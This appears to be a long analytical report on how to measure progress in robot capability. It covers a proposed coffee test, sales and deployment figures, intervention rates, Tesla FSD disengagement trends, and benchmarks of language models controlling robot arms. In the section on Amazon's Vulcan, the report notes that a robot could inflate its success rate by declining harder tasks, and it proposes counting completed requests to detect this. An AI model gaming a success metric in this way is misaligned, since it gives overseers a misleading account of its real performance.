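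The other household ratings are harder to overturn with published results. Watering a plant is one of the 30 tasks in RoboChallenge, but even a perfect score would not meet Epoch AI's definition, which requires plants and pots of different shapes and sizes. π0.7's performance on tasks it was not trained on might help with new recipes, but a robot would still have to cook the pasta, make the salad and learn a new dish from a few demonstrations. Google DeepMind's robot model achieved 96% at Mercedes-Benz on sorting parts, which does not change the rating for packages.

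Epoch AI could use its ratings to track progress in a limited way by keeping the 14 task definitions and rating the tasks again each year. The number of tasks at each stage would then be comparable from year to year. The steps between stages would still not be equal, and the last two stages depend on prices and customers as well as on what the robots can do.

### Turning the coffee test into a measurement

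A milestone can change a forecast only if people agree on what counts as reaching it. Scientific American quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying in March 2025 that the problem of humanoid robots was a few years from being solved. Six months later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. They may both be right, because a robot that does useful work but loses money could satisfy Huang without proving Brooks wrong.

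Fixing the conditions beforehand prevents this kind of argument. The robot must also do the task in a place that is new to it. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) calls doing even a simple task in a new setting the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity. People easily overlook this difficulty. When a humanoid beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026, Brooks warned in Scientific American against inferring general competence from a single performance.

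The number of trials and failures must also be public, and somebody with no stake in the result should judge the trials. Holson's contest had conditions fixed in advance and an outside judge, but it didn't require an unfamiliar place or more than one success. DYNA's napkin run had hundreds of trials, but the company chose the item and the place and reported the score itself.

A version of the coffee test that met all four conditions might work like this:

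1. **Rules.** A year ahead, the organisers publish the instruction ("make a cup of coffee"), the criteria for success and the method of choosing homes. The robot must deliver hot coffee in a cup without damaging anything or leaving a spill.
2. **Homes.** The organisers draw 20 homes at random from a pool of volunteers and keep the addresses secret. The developers get no photographs or floor plans, and can't change the software between homes.
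3. **Time limit.** Before the robot arrives, a person who has never been in the house makes coffee there. This confirms that the task is possible. The robot may take ten times as long.
4. **Trials.** The robot starts at the front door and gets one attempt per home. Nobody may steer or advise it, and the organisers control its network connection to make sure of this.
5. **Judging.** Two people who don't work for the developer score each attempt against a written checklist. They publish every result with an uncut video, and also record whether the robot found the kitchen, found the coffee and got the machine to work.

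One attempt in each of 20 homes is a better test than 20 attempts in one home, because attempts in the same kitchen have so much in common. If the robot succeeded in at least 15 of the 20 homes, the organisers could claim that its true success rate in such homes was above 50%, with less than a 5% risk of error. A robot with a true rate of 80% would succeed in at least 15 about four times in five. At the same 5% risk of error, three successes in three homes, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's version, would support only the claim that the robot succeeds more than 37% of the time.

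The test would be slow but affordable. At two homes a day, it would take two working weeks, plus time to recruit the volunteers. The organisers would have to choose homes the same way every year, because a pool with more capsule machines or tidier cupboards could raise the score even if the robots hadn't improved.

The checklist would let forecasters measure progress even while every robot was failing the test. If the best robot got the coffee machine to work in 3 of 20 homes one year and in 12 of 20 the next, it would have improved even if it spilled the coffee every time.

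## Do deployment and commercial figures reveal robot capability?

A robot in a busy warehouse can handle more objects in a week than a laboratory tests in a year, and its owner soon notices if it isn't worth keeping. Sales and fleet figures, which forecasters might use in place of a benchmark, come out regularly and cover many thousands of machines, but most count robots instead of successful tasks. The number of robots that companies buy depends on wages, prices and government policy as well as on what the robots can do.

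### Factory robots that follow a script

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, has compiled robot statistics for three decades. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024, and about 5 million are now in operation.

Epoch AI notes that the large majority of these robots follow scripted or teleoperated routines, such as welding the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. A factory could double its number of welding arms even if none of them could handle an unfamiliar object.

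Differences between countries show that robot installations depend on much besides capability. In 2025, installations rose by 20% in China and 12% in the United States, but fell by 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany. Factories in all four countries can buy much the same robots, so changes in capability can't explain the differences. IFR's president, quoted in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), attributes China's industrial modernisation to a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago. Brazil's car industry installed about three times as many robots in 2025 as in 2024, which IFR thinks was mostly due to investment by Chinese carmakers. IFR also expects high wages, labour shortages and new industrial policies to increase demand.

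Installations can also fall while the technology improves. Factories installed 542,000 robots in 2024, 2% fewer than in the record year of 2022, according to Evertiq's *Global robot demand in factories doubles over a decade* (2025).

IFR separately counts professional service robots, which mostly transport goods, guide visitors or clean floors. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* puts 2025 sales at almost 250,000. That figure covers only the 238 suppliers in IFR's sample. The sample changes every year, so part of an apparent trend could come from changes in which companies supplied data.

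### Amazon's million robots

Amazon has more than a million warehouse robots, but only a few thousand are arms that can grasp goods or parcels. 虎嗅's *亚马逊披露仓库机器人规模* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, takes these figures from an October interview with the head of Amazon's robotics division. Most of the others carry things. The Hercules robot, for example, follows a structured grid as it drives under a set of shelves, lifts it and takes it to a worker (BTW Media, *Amazon Robotics at one million machines*).

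In 2012 Amazon bought Kiva, a company whose robots carry shelves to a person, who then picks out the item. The robots don't have to do the picking, which is the hardest part of the job. Amazon could therefore reach a million robots mainly by building more of them and designing its warehouses around them. Its Hercules robots drive themselves, but only on floors prepared for them.

The number of arms is a better indicator of progress in handling objects. Amazon expects this number to more than double in 2026, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026). But it includes arms that do different jobs. Robin lifts parcels from a pile with eight suction cups, while Vulcan, which has force sensors, reaches into crowded shelves for individual products. Adding Vulcans would therefore be better evidence of progress in dexterity than adding the same number of Robins.

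Output per worker has the same problem. GeekWire's *Amazon's robot workforce hits 1 million*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the number of packages Amazon ships per employee each year rose from 175 to nearly 3,870 in a decade. Robots contributed to the increase, but the ratio would also rise if Amazon started shipping parcels that outside carriers used to handle.

### Several counts of humanoids

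Research firms disagree about how many humanoid robots companies shipped in the first half of 2026. The table combines figures from WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026), and ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The last column shows the doubling time implied by each firm's annual growth.

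| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January–June 2026 | Compared with a year earlier | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | About 19,100 | 3.7 times as many | 6.3 months |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | Nearly 4 times | About 6 months |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | 5.3 times | 5 months |
| A Chinese industry alliance | Over 30,000, from Chinese makers alone | – | – |

Even reports of a single firm's data can differ. Koetsier reports that China has 95% of the market in IDC's figures, while TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) gives a lower share. One share may be based on where the robots were made and the other on where they went.

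The research firms do agree that humanoid shipments double about every five or six months. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, found the same pace for 2022–2025 and estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. But they think the trend is probably anomalous, because it started from a tiny base and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. For robotic arms, a much older product, they estimate a doubling time of about eight years. Neither doubling time measures how fast robots are becoming more capable.

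IFR counted only about 7,000 humanoids for 2025, partly because it leaves out consumer and military models. Many of them weren't doing productive work. IFR's secretary general told Reuters, in *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026), that research institutions and companies that use the robots to generate training data had bought many of them, and that carmakers were running pilots with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants".

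It is also unclear how many humanoids work on their own. IFR's definition requires a humanoid to operate autonomously, yet IFR says that most current applications are specialised and often need teleoperation. Shipment counts don't distinguish robots that work on their own from those that a person steers all day.

Smart Analytics Global reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments in the first half of 2026, up from about 50% a year earlier. If these robots do paid work without constant help, this shift matters more than the growth in total shipments. But "commercial" could include a robot that greets visitors or performs in a shop. Counterpoint expects industrial and service work to overtake entertainment, research and data collection as the main sources of demand only over the next five years.

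Price also affects sales. Chinese makers of four-legged robots have undercut Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, and the cheapest models now cost about $1,600, according to Denain and Rivière. Annual production has grown from a few thousand to about 81,000. Some customers probably buy these robots because they are cheap, even if they can't do more than the expensive ones.

### Rides, robot-hours and revenue

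Driverless taxi companies such as Waymo publish their own totals of paid rides and of miles driven with nobody at the wheel. A completed ride resembles a successful trial more than a robot sale does, because the car has to reach the destination, though remote staff can help if it gets stuck. But a company can double its rides by doubling its fleet, without changing the software. Rides also increase when a regulator allows service in a new city or the company cuts its fares.

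Ride totals reveal even less about robots that handle objects, because driving tolerates small errors that would ruin a grasp.

Robot-hours at customers' sites would show whether customers keep their robots running, but companies publish these figures selectively and rarely in comparable form. Loki Robotics, which makes cleaning robots, claims to have run eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, but says many unusual situations required teleoperation. Unless a company reports them separately, hours with a remote operator steering the robot count the same as hours without help. Mining companies run thousands of driverless trucks from Caterpillar and Komatsu almost continuously, with little human oversight. These trucks' hours are good evidence of reliability on mine roads, where there is hardly any other traffic.

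Revenue depends on both the number of robots sold and their price. Epoch AI puts annual sales at roughly $40 billion for industrial robots, $10–15 billion for warehouse robots and $10 billion for robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers. The vacuum cleaners and mowers sell well though they can do little. If prices fall by 90%, a manufacturer has to sell ten times as many robots to keep its revenue constant, so revenue may fall even while robots improve.

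### Why interventions come closest

An intervention occurs when a person must take over from, correct or restart an autonomous robot. If the task, site, working speed and rules for stepping in stay the same, fewer interventions per hour mean the robot fails less often. A price cut or subsidy may increase robot sales, but it won't reduce the intervention rate.

A deployed robot's ordinary work also produces enough data to detect small improvements. According to 虎嗅, Amazon trained a model on records of real grasps by its warehouse robot Robin to predict which grasp would succeed. With this model, Robin succeeded in 93.73% of grasps, compared with 92.28% using a conventional strategy. The 1.45-point gain eliminated nearly a fifth of the failures. By the sample-size formula for comparing two policies, a laboratory would need about 4,900 trials of each strategy to have an 80% chance of detecting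 this difference. At 2.4 minutes per trial, that would take nearly 400 hours.

The conditions have to stay fixed. A robot that works half as fast will need about half as many interventions per hour even if it fails just as often per task, so the company also has to report throughput. The intervention rate can also change because a new supervisor steps in sooner, the robot gets easier objects, or the company rearranges the shelves to suit it. Weave came close to meeting these requirements when it compared two versions of π0.6 on its own customers' laundry.

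Intervention counts can miss some of the human work. In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, Ando describes an engineer who repeatedly restarts a robot, an operator who rewrites its instructions after it misunderstands them, and a manager who arranges access to the building before each run. A company might record none of this as an intervention. Ando proposes that robotics papers report the intervention rate, the time spent on teleoperation and the effort of getting the robot going again, or state that nobody measured them.

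### How many robots can one person look after?

The number of interventions also helps explain why sales can jump after a small improvement. Suppose a robot takes one minute per task, and each failure costs a person two minutes. If s is the success rate, c the time per task and h the time a person spends on each failure, one person can look after

N = c / ((1 − s) · h)

robots. At 95% success, a robot fails three times an hour and needs six minutes of help, so one person can look after about 10 robots.

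| Success rate | Failures per robot per hour | Help per robot per hour | Robots per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 12 minutes | 5 |
| 95% | 3 | 6 minutes | 10 |
| 99% | 0.6 | 1.2 minutes | 50 |
| 99.9% | 0.06 | 7 seconds | 500 |

These numbers leave out the time robots spend waiting for help. A person with ten robots at 95% success would be busy all the time, and if two robots failed at once, one would have to wait. The practical number of robots per person is therefore lower.

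Suppose a worker who does the job by hand earns $30 an hour and works three times as fast as the robot. An hour of the robot's work is worth $10. If the robot costs $8 an hour to own and run, $2 is left to pay for help. At 95% success, six minutes of help cost $3, so the customer loses $1 an hour. At 99% success, help costs 60 cents, so the customer gains $1.40 an hour.

The break-even point is a success rate of about 96.7%. No customer in this position would buy a robot to save money until it passed that rate, and then every one of them might want as many as possible. Sales would stay near zero for years and then rise steeply, even if the success rate had been improving steadily.

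Changes in price or wages can cause the same jump without any improvement in the robot. At 95% success, the robot would pay for itself if it cost just under $7 an hour instead of $8, or if it still cost $8 but wages rose to $36 an hour.

### Why disengagement counts for cars were hard to compare

The best-known attempt to publish intervention counts is for self-driving cars. For years, California required companies testing these cars on public roads to report their miles driven and their disengagements, which were the times the software failed and handed back control or the test driver had to take over for safety.

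These reports were useful for following one company's tests, but less so for comparing companies. Companies interpreted the definition differently, and a cautious driver takes over sooner than a relaxed one. Companies also chose where to drive. Suppose two companies have identical cars that disengage once every 20,000 miles on motorways and once every 2,000 miles in cities. The first company does 90% of its driving on motorways and reports one disengagement per 10,500 miles. The second does 90% in cities and reports one per 2,200 miles, so the first appears nearly five times better.

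The same thing can happen to one company over time. If its cars improve and it moves them to harder streets, its disengagement rate may stay constant or rise. A company could also lower its rate by adding easy motorway miles. The reports covered test driving, so they excluded the paid driverless rides that companies began offering once their cars were good enough.

The counts would be comparable only if the companies had driven the same routes in similar traffic, with drivers who followed the same rules for taking over.

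### Vulcan in the warehouse

Amazon's Vulcan is one of the few working robots with a published success rate based on thousands of attempts. It takes individual products from the highest and lowest shelf compartments, which are awkward for workers to reach. From January to March 2025, it successfully picked 4,690 of the 5,157 items it attempted, or 90.9%, according to 虎嗅. With so many attempts, the 95% interval is only 90.1% to 91.7%.

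The figure covers only the items that Vulcan tried to pick. For about 19.4% of requests, the robot couldn't find a workable plan and passed the job to a person. If the 5,157 attempts were all the remaining requests, Vulcan completed about 73% of its requests and left the rest to people. Besides taking a person's time, each handoff may require the whole set of shelves to make another trip to a worker.

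A robot could raise its success rate on attempted picks without becoming more capable, by refusing more of the difficult ones. Evaluators could detect this by measuring the share of all requests that the robot completes without help.

The figures also conflict with Epoch AI's more favourable account, which says that Vulcan calls for help in "rare cases". Epoch AI gives Vulcan's work as an example of production deployment, a category that requires more than 99% reliability. It bases its reliability estimate for such warehouse robots, over 99% and possibly 99.9%, on interviews with roboticists. Vulcan was still officially in beta in early 2025, so the two accounts may cover different periods, and the robot may have improved. Vulcan also puts products onto shelves, which may be easier than taking them off. But in early 2025, people probably ended up handling more than a quarter of picking requests.

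Throughput was low, at fewer than 60 attempts a day (5,157 in three months), so this was apparently a trial. Epoch AI describes Vulcan's speed on a single operation as close to human, but a robot that fast can still get little done if it is idle for most of the day for lack of work.

### Humanoids at a battery factory

CATL, a Chinese battery maker, uses humanoid robots to plug connectors into battery packs. The connectors are on cables that can twist and sag, so the job is harder than inserting a rigid plug. According to Epoch AI, CATL claims 99% reliability at human speed.

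If that is accurate, CATL has solved a difficult problem in manipulation, at least for its own connectors. But Epoch AI doesn't report the period covered, the number of packs or how often people intervened. The 99% could be the share of connectors that the robot inserted on its first attempt, or the share in place after several attempts. A much less capable robot could achieve the second. It also matters whether a failure takes a worker ten seconds to fix or stops the whole production line.

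If each task takes one minute and each failure requires two minutes of help, one worker could look after about 50 robots that succeed 99% of the time. CATL could support its claim by publishing how many robots each worker supervises over a full shift and how many packs those robots complete.

### Is a paying customer a good test?

Customers are harder to mislead than viewers of a video because they choose the work, need the robot to do it for months, and lose money if it fails. A developer can repeat a demonstration until it succeeds, but can't easily persuade a company to keep paying for a robot that holds up production. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, for example, unloads heavy boxes from containers for customers such as Gap. Epoch AI estimates its price at $300,000–500,000. It appears to work faster than a person, although an employee has to bring it to the right place.

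An announcement is much weaker evidence of robot capability than continued use. In October 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms, as one of Amazon's newest warehouse technologies. By 25 February 2026, Amazon had stopped using it in its operations. The company said it would continue to use the underlying technology, so it may not have concluded that the arms couldn't do the work. But anyone who had counted Blue Jay as a successful deployment in October would have had to remove it from their count four months later.

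Sales can also lag behind capability. According to Denain and Rivière, a new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. They also estimate that the current supply of precision gears would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every gear went into a humanoid. These limits would hold sales back for a while even if a much better control policy appeared tomorrow. Customers also need time to expand their use of robots. Amazon has used Vulcan in warehouses in Spokane and Hamburg since 2025 but plans to expand its use only in 2027.

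Humanoid sales seem to be ahead of capability. A laboratory that buys a humanoid to collect training data is betting on what later robots will do, and a company that buys one for a trade show needs it only to attract attention, so neither sale shows that the robot can do a job. Forecasts of humanoid shipments in 2026 also vary widely, from just over 50,000 (Counterpoint) to 90,000 (Bank of America).

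Purchases are good evidence of a robot's capability only when customers pay for completed work. The strongest evidence would be a customer buying more of the same robot for the same job, without a subsidy, after using it for a year. This would show that the robot is reliable enough for that customer's site, but not that it could do the job elsewhere, because customers choose easy tasks first and redesign their buildings to make those tasks easier.

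Such evidence could show a trend in capability only if companies published the same numbers for the same job every year, including requests received, requests completed without help, minutes of human help and items handled per hour. Amazon and CATL must already record much of this to run their operations. They have little reason to publish it, because it would show competitors how well their robots work and customers how often the robots fail.

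## Which trends in robot capability have been measured?

A few groups have fitted a doubling time to robot data. The best documented trends are for Tesla's driver assistance and for general-purpose AI models controlling a pair of robot arms, though the robot-arm trend covers only three months. Some leaderboard scores can also be dated, but nobody has combined them into one accepted scale.

### Driver assistance: one doubling in about 20 months

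METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) examined whether the growth METR had found in software tasks also appeared in other fields. The 50% time horizons for mathematics, science questions and programming were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by mouse and keyboard were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which steers the car while a driver supervises, improved more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

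METR didn't test any cars. It calculated a horizon for each version of the software from reports by Tesla drivers:

1. It took the average distance between disengagements (moments when the driver takes over) from a public tracker, which combines surveys with data from two apps.
2. It dropped versions with few city or highway miles and gave the two kinds of road equal weight.
3. It converted distance into time, assuming 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways.
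4. It multiplied the result by ln 2, or about 0.69.

The last step assumes that the car is equally likely to fail in every minute of driving. If it drives for k minutes on average between disengagements, its chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k), which equals 50% when t = k · ln 2. For example, a car that averages 200 miles between disengagements, half of them in cities, averages five hours between disengagements, so its 50% horizon is about three and a half hours.

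The horizon is a rough estimate because real failures cluster at awkward junctions and in bad weather. The doubling time is less sensitive to these assumptions. If the factor should be 0.5 instead of 0.69, every version's horizon shrinks by the same proportion and the doubling time doesn't change.

Changes in who drives, and where, can bias the slope of the trend. The FSD Community Tracker counts a disengagement as critical if the driver acted for safety, for instance to avoid an accident or stop the car from running a red light. Volunteers make that judgement. According to Fortune (2025), they log problems on the car's screen during the trip, and the tracker recognizes its top contributors each week. METR notes that people may switch FSD on only where they expect it to work well. If drivers start using a better version on harder roads, the tracker will understate the improvement.

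The mix of roads can also exaggerate progress. When Elon Musk praised FSD's "exponential" improvement in January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the city-only figure had risen from 21 to just 40 miles per critical intervention. Tesla had also moved highway driving to a neural network in late September 2024, months after city driving. After that switch, the highway figures rose in a much straighter line.

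A more serious limitation, according to METR, is that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla but doesn't publish the data needed for this calculation. The 20-month doubling time therefore describes only Tesla's product, and the best self-driving cars may have improved at a different rate.

### A jump in the newer driving data

*The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, an analysis on a personal blog, extends the tracker data to June 2026. It fits a trend to the figures below, which cover the version with the most data from each major release, plus a total for version 14.

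| FSD version | Miles per critical disengagement |
|---|---|
| 10.12.2 | 128 |
| 11.4.4 | 208 |
| 12.6.4 | 209 |
| 13.2.9 | 395 |
| 14.2.2.5 | 1,051 |
| All of version 14, to June 2026 | 1,950 |

Between the release of version 13.2.9 in May 2025 and June 2026, the distance grew almost fivefold. That is 2.3 doublings in 13 months, when METR's trend would have predicted about 0.65. But there was no progress between versions 11.4.4 and 12.6.4. When improvement is this uneven, the fitted doubling time depends heavily on where the series starts and ends.

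Recent figures are also less certain than they look. The first release of version 14 appeared to reach 9,300 city miles per critical disengagement, but that figure came from a small group of early users and fell sharply as more people drove with it. In the blog's test of whether inexperienced drivers had caused the drop, excluding anyone with under 50 miles changed the share of drives without a critical disengagement by at most half a percentage point. Among the 17 drivers with usable data on both versions 13 and 14, that share rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points, so the software had probably not got worse.

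For version 14, 76% of the drivers' records contain no critical disengagement, so the tracker needs more and more miles to measure the software as it improves. The blog's own fit gives a doubling time of 0.97 years, but the two version 14 figures account for about three quarters of the weighting. The fit's 90% range for 2032 spans a factor of roughly 100.

Tesla could measure the trend far better. Electrek notes that the company has billions of miles of FSD data and evidently records disengagements, but doesn't share them and instead announces how many times better a new version is. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports Tesla's claim that version 15 improved "the critical intervention rate by 25x", but Tesla doesn't define a critical intervention or name the baseline. A 25-fold gain on the tracker's measure would be more than four doublings in about a year.

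Tesla publishes collision figures. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* gives 1,579 serious collisions in 9.48 billion miles over twelve months, or one per six million miles. That is enough collisions to measure the rate precisely, but the rate is for the software and an attentive driver together, so it improves when drivers prevent crashes as well as when the software gets better. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a critical newsletter, argues that miles per collision have fallen. It also reports that the share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36% to 42% in about a year, so the mix of driving changed.

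### RLBench: a trend with a borrowed slope

For robot arms, METR used RLBench, a simulated benchmark of short skills such as stacking objects. It used the length of the recorded demonstrations as the time a person needs for each of the 18 standard tasks. That length depends on how fast the simulated arm moves, and a person using their own hands might need a fraction of the time.

The public leaderboard also listed only an overall score for each policy. METR could not estimate both the horizon and b, the rate at which the odds of success fall as tasks get longer, from a single number, so it assumed b was about 0.6, the average on its software tasks.

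This assumption largely determines how fast robots seem to improve. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 18 tasks take the same time T. A policy with score s then has a horizon of

T · 2^(ln(s / (1 − s)) / b)

The best RLBench scores rose from about 48% in 2022 to 89.4% in January 2026. If the slope b is 0.6, the horizon grew from 0.9T to 11.7T, or 3.7 doublings. The same scores give 1.8 doublings if b is 1.2 and 7.4 if b is 0.3. METR found this error in its own data on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with a slope much steeper than 0.6, where assuming 0.6 made growth look too fast.

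Time may also be a poor measure of difficulty for robots. Wiping a table for five minutes may be easier than plugging in a cable, which takes two seconds. METR found that the length of a video barely affected how well models answered questions about it, and decided that a time horizon was the wrong measure for that task. METR leaves RLBench out of the summary of its findings, and lists task-by-task RLBench results among the data it would like to have, since they would show whether longer tasks are harder.

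### Language models at the controls

*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) measured a trend directly on a physical robot. It tested 15 configurations of nine general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with some models run at several settings. The title refers to an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise.

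The robot was an I2RT YAM with two arms and three cameras. The team took six tasks from RoboDojo: stacking bowls, storing objects in a safe, sorting objects, capping a pen, packing and pouring fruit, and standing bottles upright. They ran 20 trials per task for each configuration, 1,800 in total.

In each trial, the model receives the instruction and the camera images, then specifies a target position, angle and opening for each gripper. Software calculates the joint angles and blocks large, sudden movements. After the arms move, the model receives new images and specifies the next targets. A trial ends after 40 such actions, or earlier if the model stops or the hardware fails.

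Models get partial credit. In the safe task, a model gets 25% for each of the three objects it puts inside and the last 25% for closing the lid. It keeps the credit for a stage even if it later undoes that stage. GPT-6 Astra, one of the models tested, graded the camera footage, and the paper doesn't report how often a person would have agreed with its grades.

Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, with 48.4%, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. The scores include credit for partly completed tasks, so a robot that always put two objects into the safe and then ran out of actions would score 50% without ever completing the task. Results varied greatly between tasks. The five stronger models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of trials, but no model ever stood both bottles upright. That failure was partly due to the set-up, because the bottles were far from the robot's base and the software limited how far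 the grippers could tilt.

Leet and colleagues fitted a line to the logarithm of the average score against release date, using only configurations that set a record. The fit gives a doubling time of 53.9 days. When they left out one record-setter at a time, the estimate ranged from 44.3 to 61.1 days. Resampling the trials gave a 95% interval of 36.1 to 59.5 days. Much of that spread depends on whether Argon, which leads by 0.13 points, counts as a record.

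July's models can be compared with September's because the experiment kept the robot, tasks and instructions the same, and 120 trials per configuration are enough to detect a large improvement. The newer models failed less often, and the reasons can be identified. GPT-5.6 Sol closed its gripper on nothing in 64% of its attempts to grasp an object, compared with 32–39% for Astra, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

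Its doubling time is much weaker evidence, because three months of data is too little to tell steady growth from a single jump. Astra, at high reasoning effort, scored 42.5% in early September. Argon scored 48.4% about four weeks later, which was only 14% higher. At that pace, doubling would take about five months. Most of the growth therefore came before or with Astra, when one generation of models replaced another.

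The score also can't keep doubling, because at the fitted rate the best score would reach the maximum of 100% eight weeks after Argon. According to Leet and colleagues, models can usually identify the next step, and they keep making progress until they use up their 40 actions or make a mistake they can't undo, such as knocking an object off the table. A model that needs half as many actions for each stage can therefore nearly double its score without learning to do anything new. With a higher action limit, all the models would probably score higher, and the trend could look quite different.

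The intervals of 36 to 61 days don't account for any of these uncertainties. They reflect chance variation in the trials and the influence of individual models, but a different set of six tasks or a different robot might give a different rate.

Speed and cost also improved quickly. The best rate rose from 12.4 to 54.4 completed stages an hour in 57 days, and the lowest cost per stage fell from $2.36 to $0.38. But the fastest model, Astra on a premium "ultrafast" service, costs $4.51 per stage, 12 times as much as the cheapest model. On the ordinary service, Astra completes 31.5 stages an hour at the same reasoning effort, so much of the speed gain came from faster computing. Leet and colleagues call these trends exploratory because they rest on four records for speed and three for cost.

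### π0.5 and the leaderboards

A leaderboard with fixed tasks can produce a longer series of scores if its organisers keep adding policies, but not all of them do. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that the developers of PolaRiS tested only the policies they chose when they wrote their paper, so the PolaRiS scores cover a single point in time.

Physical Intelligence's π0.5, released in 2025, was still second on the simulated benchmark RoboLab in mid-2026, behind a new model from NVIDIA. According to the essay, older robot policies stay near the top far longer than older language models do. The essay attributes this partly to π0.5's training data, tens of thousands of hours of high-quality robot recordings that many newer competitors have yet to collect. NVIDIA's staff also ran all the RoboLab tests, which made cheating difficult but limited the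 number of policies tested, so a policy can keep a high rank because nobody has tested better ones.

By 13 November, π0.5 had dropped to 15th of 21 on NVIDIA's list, with its success rate still at 28.0%. The table shows how the best scores on several benchmarks changed, along with the change in the odds of success.

| Benchmark | Period | Best score at the start | Best score at the end | Growth in the odds |
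|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLBench (simulated) | 2022 to January 2026 | 48% | 89.4% | 9 times |
| Table30 (physical) | October 2025 to November 2026 | 43% | About 70% | 3 times |
| RoboLab (simulated), all systems | Mid-2026 to November 2026 | 36.8% | 86.0% | 11 times |
| RoboLab, VLAs only | Mid-2026 to November 2026 | 28.0% | 49.2% | 2.5 times |

The two RoboLab rows cover the same tasks and months but show very different progress. The best VLA score rose from 28.0% (π0.5) to 49.2% (BiMind v0.5), but the overall leader, AMP1, is an agentic language model, not a VLA. A forecaster who plots only VLAs will miss the largest gain, while one who plots every system is partly measuring the arrival of a new method. Either choice is reasonable, depending on whether the forecast is about VLAs or about all robot systems.

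Growth in the odds also can't be compared directly between benchmarks, because their slopes differ. Table30 is the only physical test in the table, and its organisers let each team fine-tune its policy on the test tasks. RoboLab's series may not continue in its present form, because NVIDIA has paused submissions while it revises the process.

The leaders also differ from one benchmark to another, and the essay concludes that no policy dominates them all. It mentions a third leaderboard, MolmoSpaces, which includes mobile robots. There, hybrids of learned models and conventional motion planning compete with VLAs.

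### Why scaling laws are not trends

Researchers have also looked for scaling laws, formulas that predict how a policy improves with more training data, computing power or network size. A typical one is

error = A · D^(−γ) + E

where D is the amount of data, E is the error that no amount of data removes, and A and γ are constants fitted to experiments. If γ is 0.3, ten times as much data halves the part of the error that data can remove.

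Many such studies measure the error between a policy's predicted movements and those in recorded demonstrations, which doesn't require running a robot. But the success rate can stay flat as this error falls, then rise suddenly. One ManipulationNet task, for example, is to insert a peg into a hole with a clearance of 0.1 mm. A robot that doesn't feel its way into the hole will fail almost as often with an error of 0.4 mm as with 0.8 mm, and will start to succeed only when the error is close to the clearance.

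Other studies plot success rates on physical robots against the amount of data, usually within one laboratory. In related work, the Toyota team estimated how many demonstrations pretraining saves. The estimate can help Toyota decide how much data to collect, but a laboratory with different arms and tasks can't assume the same saving.

Even a perfect scaling law predicts performance from data, not time. To get dates from it, a forecaster would have to predict how much robot data companies will collect each year and how varied it will be. The law also holds the policy's design fixed to isolate the effect of data, so it can't predict what happens when somebody replaces the design, as AMP1's developers apparently did on RoboLab.

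### Why there is no established robot index

Few robot policies have scores on several benchmarks, so an index like Epoch AI's would have little to link the tests. Many of the existing links are doubtful because laboratories retrain policies for each test. The versions of π0.5 tested on LIBERO, Table30 and RoboDojo are three different networks trained from the same original policy. Each score depends on that policy, the demonstrations, the fine-tuning and the people who did it. An index could treat each combination of these as a separate entry, but then π0.5 would no longer connect the three tests.

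General-purpose models seem to make robot results easier to compare, since the same model can attempt any robot task without retraining. Several groups tested GPT-6 Astra within weeks of its release. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) covers RoboDojo's simulated tasks, and Leet and colleagues also summarise a study by Jia and colleagues on real robot arms.

| Test of Astra | Tasks | How Astra controls the arms | Result |
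|---|---|---|---|
| *An Unexpected Robot Policy* | 42 RoboDojo tasks, simulated | It chooses target positions | 22.5% success in 2,100 trials |
| Leet and colleagues | 6 RoboDojo tasks, physical | It chooses target positions, at most 40 times | 42.5% with partial credit, at high reasoning effort |
| Jia and colleagues | 5 other tasks in 8 versions, physical | It chooses targets or writes its own control programs | At least 80% success in 7 of the 8 versions |

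Astra scored 22.5% on RoboDojo's simulated tasks, higher than all 40 public policies. But the team that ran those tests stopped its experiments on physical robots after 33 trials because Astra kept commanding unsafe movements that damaged the equipment. In the study by Jia and colleagues, Astra usually succeeded, but a task could take tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars. The results differ so much because the tests used different tasks, scoring, time limits and software around the model.

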